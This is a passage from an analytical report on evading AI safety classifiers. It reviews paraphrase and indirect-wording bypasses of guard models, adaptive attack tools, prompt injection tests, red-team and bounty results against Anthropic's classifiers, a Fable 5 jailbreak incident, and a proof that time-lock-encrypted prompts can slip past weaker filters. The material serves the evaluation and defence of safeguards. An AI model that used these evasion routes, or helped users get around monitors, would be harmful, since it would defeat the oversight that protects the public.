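| Llama Guard 3, large | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, small | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, large | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, small | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, large | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
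| ShieldGemma, small | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Half of the answers that the large Llama Guard classified as unsafe with high confidence had at least one paraphrase that it classified as safe. The share of all paraphrases that got through could be much lower. If an answer has ten paraphrases and each independently has a 7% chance of changing the verdict, there is a 52% chance that at least one will. The round percentages for unsafe answers suggest that this group was small. The safe group must have been much larger, since a rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 answers.

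A label flip also doesn't show which verdict was wrong. The guard may have missed a hateful answer in its new wording, or it may have wrongly flagged the original.

### The same problem with self-analysis requests

Suppose a classifier for extraction attempts flags any request with a harm score above 0.50, and a homeowner wants to know why Claude recommended a new boiler. If she writes "Explain how you got there", her request scores 0.38 and she gets an explanation, but "Explain how you reasoned" scores 0.57 and gets a refusal. The scores are invented, but a classifier that has learned to treat "reasoned" as a trigger word could behave this way.

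Rewording after a refusal, which Anthropic recommends to developers, would help someone trying to copy the model as much as it helps her.

Pinneri and Louizos didn't test requests like these, so we can't use their rates to estimate how often a classifier would refuse the homeowner. To find out, a tester could send a deployed classifier fifty ordinary self-analysis requests, each in five wordings, and count how many requests it refuses in some wordings but not others.

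### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all the paraphrases of an answer similar scores. For each set of n paraphrases they chose a target score T and reduced

error = (|p₁ − T| + |p₂ − T| + … + |pₙ − T|) ÷ n

where p₁ to pₙ are the guard's safety scores. This needs no human labels, but the choice of target matters. Using the average made the guards more consistent partly by pushing scores upward, so that they rated more answers safe, and their accuracy on a separate test fell.

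The researchers solved this by checking whether the scores were lopsided. For example, five invented scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95 average 0.50, exactly the threshold. But most of them are low, with a tail of high ones, so the method uses the 25th percentile, 0.25, as the target. If most scores are high with a tail of low ones, it uses the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, it uses the 40th, a slightly cautious choice.

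The average flip rate across the three score groups and six guards fell from 36% to 15%. Accuracy rose for five of the six guards, usually by about two percentage points or less.

That average gives the small unsafe group as much weight as the much larger safe group. The researchers also divided the answers at a score of 0.5, with more mixed results. Flips from unsafe to safe became less common in all six guards, but flips from safe to unsafe, which are worse for harmless users, became more common in five. For the small ShieldGemma, they rose from 0.8% to 3.6%. The cautious targets may partly explain these increases, because they pull some scores down toward the threshold.

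A more consistent guard can still be wrong. Before training, the large Llama Guard gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, so the guard now flagged both. ShieldGemma became much more consistent, but its accuracy only rose from about 48% to 49%.

The researchers also rewrote answers in styles the guards hadn't seen in training, such as legal language and pirate talk. Before training, this flipped the verdict on 6% to 49% of the answers the guards had confidently rated safe, compared with under 1% for ordinary paraphrases. Training lowered this rate for three guards and raised it for the other three.

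### What happened to calibration

Calibration is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. If a guard is 90% confident about a thousand answers and right about 900 of them, it is well calibrated on those answers. To measure the mismatch, Pinneri and Louizos sorted answers into groups by score and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

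If a guard is 90% confident but 70% accurate on half the answers and perfectly calibrated on the other half, its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

The consistency training improved calibration in four of the six guards. Calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.19 for the small Llama Guard and from 0.26 to 0.18 for the large one, with smaller improvements for ShieldGemma. It rose from 0.05 to 0.09 and from 0.09 to 0.13 for the two versions of Granite Guardian, which were well calibrated to begin with. The paper claims an improvement of "up to 40%", but the largest in its results is about 35%.

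A developer can also adjust calibration without retraining by dividing every logit by the same positive number, a method called temperature scaling. With a threshold of 0.5, this doesn't prevent any label flips, because each logit keeps its sign and every verdict stays the same. The paper reports that temperature scaling cut ShieldGemma's flip rate for uncertain answers from about 50% to 3%, but only because the new scores changed which answers counted as uncertain.

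### Wordings prepared in advance

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested guards on 647 harmful requests, each written at three levels of directness. Language models checked that the intent stayed the same, and two people confirmed this for a sample. Karne set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

The last column below covers 344 requests that Google's Gemma 4 model refused in their bluntest wording but answered in a less direct one.

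| Guard model | Flagged in blunt wording | Flagged in indirect wording | Missed among the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 153 |

For 297 of the 344 indirect requests, two separate graders both judged at least one of Gemma's answers harmful when read as a reply to the original request, so most of these requests were not simply milder versions. The guards matter most for these requests because Gemma would have refused the blunt versions anyway. Even when Karne loosened the thresholds until the guards flagged 10% of harmless prompts, the guards still missed over a third of the 344.

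Reading the model's activations didn't solve the problem, since two probes and a related method each missed between 259 and 270 of these requests. Combining two monitors barely helped if the total false positive rate had to stay at 1%. Anthropic's probe and external classifier did complement each other, but the findings don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic built its pair for a few kinds of weapons and tested it on recorded attacks, while Karne combined general-purpose monitors.

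Karne also looked for the cause inside Qwen3Guard by shifting its activations on indirect requests toward blunt wording, using the average difference between the two and leaving the text unchanged. On requests that Gemma would answer, the share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A shift calculated from harmless requests alone raised it to 96%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. The guard apparently treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm.

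After training on harmful requests in all three wordings, Qwen3Guard caught 98% of the harmful indirect requests that Gemma would answer, up from 24%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests, up from 0.6%, because every indirect example in its training had been harmful. When Karne added harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data, the guard flagged 1.1% of harmless indirect requests and still caught 89% of the harmful ones. However, it flagged about 9% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, compared with 0.4% before any training.

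A more obvious remedy can backfire. Karne trained another version of the guard on the harmful requests in their original wording, together with 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It caught under 4% of the harmful indirect requests, far fewer than the untrained guard. Many of the harmless prompts were indirect, so the guard had learned to classify indirect requests as harmless.

The same could happen to a classifier for extraction attempts if its developer added many harmless self-analysis requests to the training data but no similarly worded extraction attempts.

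### What a fixed test can hide

Rewording requests can make a classifier miss more harmful ones and flag more harmless ones, or reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), developers compared their guard model of that name with other guards on clean and altered requests. One of the others, Llama Guard 4, missed 38% of the harmful requests in the clean set and only 16% in the altered set, but the share of harmless requests it flagged rose from 7% to 24%. Measuring only missed attacks would therefore make it look better at handling altered requests.

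A classifier's verdict can change even when the user's words stay the same. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested how verdicts change when software adds retrieved documents to the text a classifier reads. Verdicts on users' requests flipped 10.9% of the time on average, and most flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

A fixed test can also make a guard model look better than it is if the model saw the test prompts in training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) gave ten guard models 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard classified 91% of the public prompts correctly and 34% of the new ones. The new prompts were different requests, not paraphrases of the public ones, and may have been harder.

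The mix of harmless prompts and attacks explains some of the gaps Young reports. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell from 51% on the public prompts to 25% on the new ones, but about 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversation, which it almost always let through, while nearly all the new prompts were attacks. Young's totals imply that it caught roughly a fifth of the attacks in each set. On attacks alone, Qwen3Guard's detection rate still fell from about 91% to 30%.

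Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) found in *Less Diverse, Less Safe* that adversarial queries prepared with one open model got past four guard classifiers about 82% of the time on average, although nobody had adapted the queries to those guards.

### Wordings adapted to the classifier

Most of the recent adaptive comparisons come from developers of new defenses, who have an interest in showing that older ones fail. In *SelfGrader* (2026), three automated attack tools adjusted their prompts using feedback from a guard and the model it protected. When Llama Guard checked the prompts, the tools succeeded on 14% to 77% of requests, averaging 43%. Testing with only the least effective tool would have made the guard look much more reliable. The new defense reduced the average by about 40 percentage points.

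In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that the model reads, such as a web page. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks on several defenses rarely succeeded in fixed tests but succeeded up to 50% of the time in adaptive tests. The fixed tests used 420 cases and the adaptive tests used 40 from a "vulnerable subset", so part of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

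The defense in *AttriGuard* (2026) held up much better than others against adaptive attacks. With up to 200 attempts per case, the attacks succeeded in 4 of 61 cases on a Gemini model and 6 of 61 on a Llama model. The defense is designed to identify what caused the model to use a software tool, which may be why rewording helps an attacker less. The sample is small, and the test comes from the defense's own developers.

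### Published guards and deployed systems

Few of these results concern the layered systems that protect models such as Claude or ChatGPT. Young left out commercial classifiers because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. A large developer's classifiers may change their verdicts less often than the published guards, especially if they cover a narrow subject and check the whole exchange. However, I found no published paraphrase test of them.

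An adaptive attacker can also evade a guard more easily if he has downloaded it, because he can see its exact score for every wording and make as many attempts as his computer allows. Against a deployed system, he may see only a refusal, he risks losing his account, and another safeguard may stop a wording that gets past the first. These obstacles should slow him down, but only red-teaming deployed systems can show by how much.

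## What attack tests on deployed classifiers have found

Red-teamers have spent thousands of hours attacking the classifiers that protect Claude, and a few got past them. The seriousness of these breaches depends on what the attackers obtained, how long it took them, and whether they could have repeated it. An attacker has to do well on six measures to evade a classifier reliably.

| Measure | What the attacker needs |
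|---|---|
| Success per attempt | The technique works often enough to be worth repeating |
| Breadth | It works on all the forbidden requests his project depends on |
| Quality | The answers are about as good as an unprotected model's |
| Effort | He can find and use the technique with the time and skill he has |
| Survival | It still works after the developer updates the classifier |
| Later detection | He finishes before anyone reviews his conversations and closes his account |

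None of the tests below covers all six measures. The last two are especially hard to test because red-teamers have the developer's permission, so they don't worry about losing their accounts, and they can stop once they have shown a weakness exists.

Most of the detailed results come from tests that Anthropic ran or commissioned. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's safeguards against help with weapons meet its own standard, but the public version omits material that could help attackers. That is a sensible precaution, but outsiders have to take part of the argument on trust.

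### The first tests, in 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested their improved classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, some designed to get around classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%.

The drop is large, but 4.4% is the success rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker drawing prompts from this collection would need about 16 for an even chance of at least one success. The test also used a fixed set of prompts, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who change their approach after each refusal.

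Over two months, 183 active participants had already spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the earlier prototype. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make Claude answer ten forbidden questions, and none of them found one. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which ought to have made it hard to get past.

A public challenge in February 2025 was a better test of a usable system. It had eight questions about chemical weapons and probably used the improved version of the system, which covered only that subject. Nearly 14,000 people tried it, and the 339 who got past at least one question spent a combined 3,700 hours or so on it.

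The system held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another participant's jailbreak borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of an answer and make substantial changes for some questions. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

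Measured by the effort required, this result is fairly good for the defender, since only about 1% of the people who showed any skill got to the end. But the classifiers did not stop everybody, and a week was enough to get past them.

Two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone who wanted to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and trained the classifiers on what it learned. But a government or a criminal group could spend much longer than a week, and would have more at stake than a $20,000 prize.

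### Red-teaming the 2026 system

For the next generation of classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues counted what they called high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack qualified if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each of those answers had to meet at least half as many of the grader's criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

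The counts below are Anthropic's own. They cover the older pair of classifiers and the three designs that replaced it.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cascade without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

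Anthropic correctly describes the last rate as the lowest of any technique it has evaluated, but the rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the final system and the cascade were equally hard to break, and the six vulnerabilities found in the two of them fell at random among the attempts, the final system would have had one or none about half the time. The result is therefore almost no evidence that the final system is harder to break than the cascade, although it takes much less compute to run.

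The evidence that the newer designs beat the original pair is stronger. The newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original pair. A gap that wide would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, but the researchers changed the questions and the rewards between rounds, which could account for some of it.

The time successful attacks took is at least as informative. Four jailbreaks of the older pair drew answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model's, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The exchange classifier had one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours. For the cascade, the average high-risk vulnerability took 33 hours to find, so it did worse than the exchange classifier on this measure even though the rates per attempt were the same.

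An "attempt" may also take very little work. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the final system in just over 1,700 hours, or nearly two a minute. They probably used software to send many of them.

Nobody in those 1,700 hours found an attack that answered all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. On this basis, Anthropic states that no one has found a universal jailbreak for the system, but this is a strict standard. An attack that answered six questions in half the detail would count as a high-risk vulnerability rather than a universal jailbreak, though it could still be of some use to someone who already knew part of the subject.

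The cascade's test results are a reason to be cautious about such a result. Participants in the bounty program, in which Anthropic pays people who find weaknesses, also failed to find a jailbreak for the cascade that matched an unprotected model on every question. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system may be better, or the same experts may not have tested it for as long.

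Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse, which is more encouraging for the defender. Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks of the kind that had worked against the older classifiers and measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered graduate-level science questions under each. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. Guessing would score 25% on this four-option multiple-choice test, so answers under the second attack were not much better than guesses. The researchers expect that attackers can find other techniques that reduce accuracy less than either of these.

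### Attacks on Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with classifiers that cover much more of cybersecurity and biology. In tests where nobody tried to evade them, Anthropic found that the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. This shows only that the classifiers recognize undisguised attacks.

An outside partner then tried single messages that asked for help with planning a cyberattack, writing exploit code or avoiding detection. Fable complied with none of them, even when the partner added one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But developers are best prepared for publicly known techniques, and an attacker rarely has to stop after one message. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has since warned about this kind of test, because a model may handle the first message well and respond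 inappropriately by the fifth.

0DIN's *claude-fable-5*, a results page from a company that sells a scanner for weaknesses in AI models, lists 33 successes in 5,049 attacks, or 0.65%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the partner's finding of zero successes, since the attacks were different and 0DIN may define success more loosely. Both tests were fixed, so they probably underestimate how often attacks can succeed.

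Anthropic also ran an adaptive test. An automated red-teamer had 400 turns to get Fable to complete a short hacking task, and it could rewind or start again whenever a classifier blocked it. The red-teamer succeeded 5.4% of the time with Fable, compared with 56.6% with Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media.

This 5.4% isn't directly comparable to the 4.4% from 2025, because an attempt in 2025 was one prompt and here it was a run of 400 turns. If each turn had the same independent chance of success, 5.4% per run would be about 1 in 7,200 per turn. The turns weren't independent, because the program could learn from each block, but the calculation shows how much a success rate depends on what counts as an attempt.

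Most of the tasks in this test were simple, and Anthropic says they don't represent real hacking. At launch, the company had not seen a successful jailbreak of the production system on more complex and realistic tasks. Complexity helps the defender on the measure of quality, because a real operation has many steps and the attacker has to get all of them past the classifiers.

Participants in an outside bounty program spent over 1,000 hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak. The 2025 challenge and the tests of the 2026 system each involved more effort, so by itself this result is weaker than either of those. Outside red-teaming organizations also found no universal jailbreak for long tasks in which the model works on its own.

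However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress toward a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic calls a brief initial testing window. The announcement doesn't specify how far the institute got. Of the results published at launch, this one should probably lower our confidence the most, because the testers were skilled, didn't work for Anthropic, and made progress quickly.

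In the model's system card, Anthropic described breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That seems fair given the evidence it had on 9 June, but the US government still restricted the model three days later.

### The suspension and return of Fable 5

The order followed Amazon's report that Fable had found several software vulnerabilities and written code to exploit one. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States.

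Accounts of what led to the order differ. Anthropic mentions only Amazon's report and says it moved quickly to deal with the bypass. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department stepped in when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. CNAS calls the order unprecedented.

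The two sides also had different concerns, and Anthropic's defense was about capability. It gave the same vulnerabilities to weaker models and found that many could identify them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. If those results are right, attackers gained nothing from Fable that they couldn't have gotten elsewhere.

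That is a good argument about the particular answers in Amazon's report, but a weaker one about the technique. A technique demonstrated on answers of little value may also work on more dangerous ones, so officials had reason to ask what else it would get from the model. To find out, someone would have to try it on vulnerabilities that only a model like Fable can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but the tests it describes only tried other models on the same vulnerabilities and did not try the technique on harder ones.

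Officials seem to have treated any bypass as a reason to withdraw the model. If they applied that standard consistently, no company could release a capable model, because testers have found some way past every system discussed here.

Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The technique survived for less than three weeks, and nobody could use the model for most of that time.

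The 99% block rate covers only one known technique, however, and attackers can vary it. Changes in wording alone can get past many published guards, so the rate doesn't show how well the classifier would block the next variant. Blocking the known version also led to more false positives for programmers.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of the UK institute, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". The praise for the old safeguards is striking because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. However, this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, and it includes no numbers.

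The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable came back the next day. For nearly three weeks, its users had been unable to use it even for harmless requests.

### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad the Amazon jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which scores each jailbreak on four questions.

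| Question | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take the attacker beyond the tools he already has? | Existing tools or weaker models do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth: how many different tasks does it work on? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization: how much work is it to turn the technique into an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
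| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic can't lower the level, but it can raise it if the sum seems to understate the danger, for instance when a narrow and unreliable technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

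If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any tool could find it, would rate as serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner can already detect the flaw.

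If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon jailbreak would also be CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything it unlocked. The scale therefore settles the June dispute in Anthropic's favor, so it deserves scrutiny. The rule makes sense for deciding what to fix first, because closing a hole in Fable does little good if the attacker can use another model. But it makes a jailbreak's rating depend partly on how careless other developers are. Officials in June would also still have had to ask whether the answers in the report were the most the technique could get.

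Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic promised a program for security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable, and promised the government earlier access to future models. Earlier access might have helped more than the scale would have, since officials could have tried the safeguards before the launch.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since published version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework keeps the four questions under slightly different names and scores each from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The combined rating ranges from low to critical.

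Capability gain matters even more in this version because it limits the final rating in both directions. A 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as one with no safeguards. A 3 for scope means the jailbreak works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. The forum says a developer should handle a jailbreak rated zero through its ordinary policies, and that the rating doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

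Both scales are about cyberattacks, so neither would help much in assessing an extraction attempt. A technique that got Fable to reveal its full reasoning trace could help a rival developer a lot without improving anyone's ability to hack. Anthropic does address one kind of self-analysis request in its draft. It says that techniques for getting Claude to reveal its system prompt aren't a cybersecurity risk, and that it doesn't intend to prevent them because it publishes those prompts. Other companies that build products on Claude may want to keep their own prompts private.

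None of the attack tests in this section measured the "reasoning_extraction" classifier either. We know roughly how many hours a skilled person needs to get weapons information past an older version of Anthropic's classifiers, but not how long it would take to get a reasoning trace past the classifier that stopped the expense-claims developer.

### OpenAI, Google and the open models

The published results mostly don't show how different companies' systems would perform against the same attacks. OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra leave out its production classifiers, and Google's error figures for its Gemini probes come from prepared test data, so neither can be compared directly with Anthropic's counts from red-teaming.

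*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, reports the nearest thing to a common test. It used 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gave a harmful response 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

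That is about 800 harmful responses from the open model and at most 18 from each of the two best. The gap may come partly from classifiers and partly from the models' own training, but a count of harmful responses doesn't separate the two. The rates also don't show how long each system would withstand a person who keeps adapting. An attacker who can choose his model will look at those with the highest rates, and a user who runs an open model on his own computer can leave out any classifier that came with it.

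Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model the way attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code, and having cybersecurity experts judge whether what it builds is dangerous. A simple count of violations can miss the quality of the answer, because a model that agrees to write malware fails the test even if the malware doesn't run and so doesn't help the attacker. The researchers also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, so a system can't score well by blocking everything.

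### Detecting misuse after the answer

An attacker who gets an answer past a blocking classifier can still be caught if the developer later reads the conversation. Anthropic's self-assessment is meant to catch attackers at this stage. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that after each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking the model to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether it refused the request, along with a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see the instruction or the report.

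The method takes little extra compute because the model has just processed the conversation and still has the results in memory, so it only has to read the instruction and write a few more words. The researchers also expect the method to improve with each new model, since the same model holds the conversation and assesses it.

The post confirms the figures the press reported for Fable 5, a catch rate of 78% (94% for high-priority conversations) and a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would still produce about 10,000 mistaken flags, which is presumably why the assessment includes a priority score.

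A single harmful conversation therefore has about a 22% chance of escaping detection. If the chances were independent, an attacker who needs five conversations would have a 0.22⁵, or about 0.05%, chance of escaping every time. But they probably aren't independent, because a way of presenting the project that seems innocent to Claude in the first conversation may well seem innocent in the other four, so the attacker's true chance could be anywhere up to 22%.

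A more basic reason for doubt is that the main model also assesses the result, so a jailbreak that gets it to comply with a request it should have refused could also distort its assessment. Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss harmful activity, especially from people who deliberately try to get around it, according to Business Today. The 78% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of skilled attackers that Anthropic would catch.

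Zhang and colleagues say that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. This is the developer's own claim. It also means that people had been misusing Claude on a large scale without setting off the other safeguards, or at least without anyone connecting the flags they raised.

Detecting misuse after the fact also depends on keeping records. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* describes a failure that involved no jailbreak. From May 2025, an internal setting switched off the biological weapons classifiers on the platforms where outside contractors rate Claude's answers, and stopped the system from recording alerts. Anthropic took eleven months to close the gap, by which time about 50,000 contractors had access to the platforms and the unprotected traffic had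 reached nearly 133 million exchanges. Many of the firms that recruited the contractors had no screening that would have stopped even an unsophisticated bad actor.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review about 133 million past exchanges. The model flagged 1,197, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. People read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a good or a bad purpose. They read only flagged exchanges, so they would not have seen any misuse the model missed. Anthropic concluded that similar undiscovered problems are now more likely, and raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

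## Whether evasion can be ruled out in principle

Given enough time, skilled testers have usually found a way past the classifiers they attacked. There are three arguments that no classifier, however good, can stop every attack. They concern computing power, forbidden results that someone can assemble from harmless parts, and the number of attempts an attacker can make.

### A filter with less computing power than the model

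Developers want a classifier to use much less computing power than the model it guards, because it has to check everyone's requests. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that this saving leaves a gap that attackers can exploit. Their main theorem is about filters that check prompts from outside the model, and it has four premises:

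1. The filter runs much faster than the model.
2. The filter's developer can try out prompts on the model, but the filter can't read the model's internal workings.
3. Innocent users write a wide variety of prompts, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to set but slow to solve, however many computers work on it at once. In the best-known kind, the setter multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n and picks a starting number r. The solver squares r, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this t times:

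solution = r^(2^t) mod n

With the primes 7 and 11, n is 77. Starting from 2, ten squarings modulo 77 give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The setter knows the primes, so she can instead divide 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, take the remainder of 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut for a solver who doesn't have them.

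In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a time-lock puzzle as the key, and disguises the result as an ordinary prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and answer the request, but the filter doesn't. The theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model, and a quick way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist, but cryptographers have several candidates, including some meant to withstand quantum computers.

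The theorem proves only that such a model exists. The proof constructs one that looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions in them, and Ball and colleagues admit that this behavior may be contrived. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a talk by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out that the theorem doesn't show that any given deployed model is already open to jailbreaks. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the theorem.

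A later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), replies that an outside body that imposes a filter can't see inside the model, so its filter has to work for every possible model. That is a good argument for a regulator to consider, but it applies less to Anthropic, which trains both Claude and the classifiers around it. Quanta Magazine also reports that other researchers, inspired by the theorem, exploited a gap in computing power to get past the safeguards of several commercial chatbots. Their experiment, rather than the proof, shows that the gap can matter in practice.

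The theorem also requires the filter to run for far fewer steps than the model. In Marinov and Fitzgerald's version, the model can take t sequential steps, and the theorem covers filters limited to well under t^ε steps, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the model took a million steps, the filter would have to take well under a thousand. A filter with a hundredth of the model's running time could take ten thousand steps, so the theorem wouldn't cover it. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability, which goes well beyond what they prove.

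Their second theorem covers filters that check answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. However, it assumes that the harm in an answer is hard to recognize, as with a business plan whose bad effects appear only years later. The theorem doesn't apply when a filter can easily detect the harm, as it often can with plain instructions for making a poison.

An older argument, made by Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues in *LLM Censorship* (2023), starts from the fact that models can write programs. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine every program's behavior from its code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) concludes from this that no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program and nothing else. But a guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones, which is how a safety margin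 is meant to work. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited.

### Whether reading activations closes the gap

A linear probe reads the model's activations, so the premise that the filter can't read the model's internal workings doesn't apply to it. The model solves the puzzle before the probe reads the activations, so the probe doesn't have to solve it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that such monitors can be harder to bypass than filters that only read text, since they depend on the model's own processing of its response.

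So the theorem doesn't rule out a probe that catches every attack, but that doesn't mean anyone can build one. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier proof that, for certain simple kinds of model, someone can plant a behavior that even an inspector with full access can't detect. A company that trains its own model has less reason to worry about this than one that uses someone else's.

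Experiments give modest support for reading activations. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read activations from the original exchange, and others from a reworded or reformatted copy. In every setting, monitors that read the original scored a changed answer above an unchanged one more often than the best alternative did, but by at most 1.4 percentage points.

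The advantage was larger for exchanges in which rewording the input changed the model's behavior. However, even the monitors that read a copy processed it with the full-sized model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a small, separate filter would miss. Probes also have weaknesses, since the ones Karne tested missed most of the indirectly worded requests.

### Assembling a forbidden result from harmless parts

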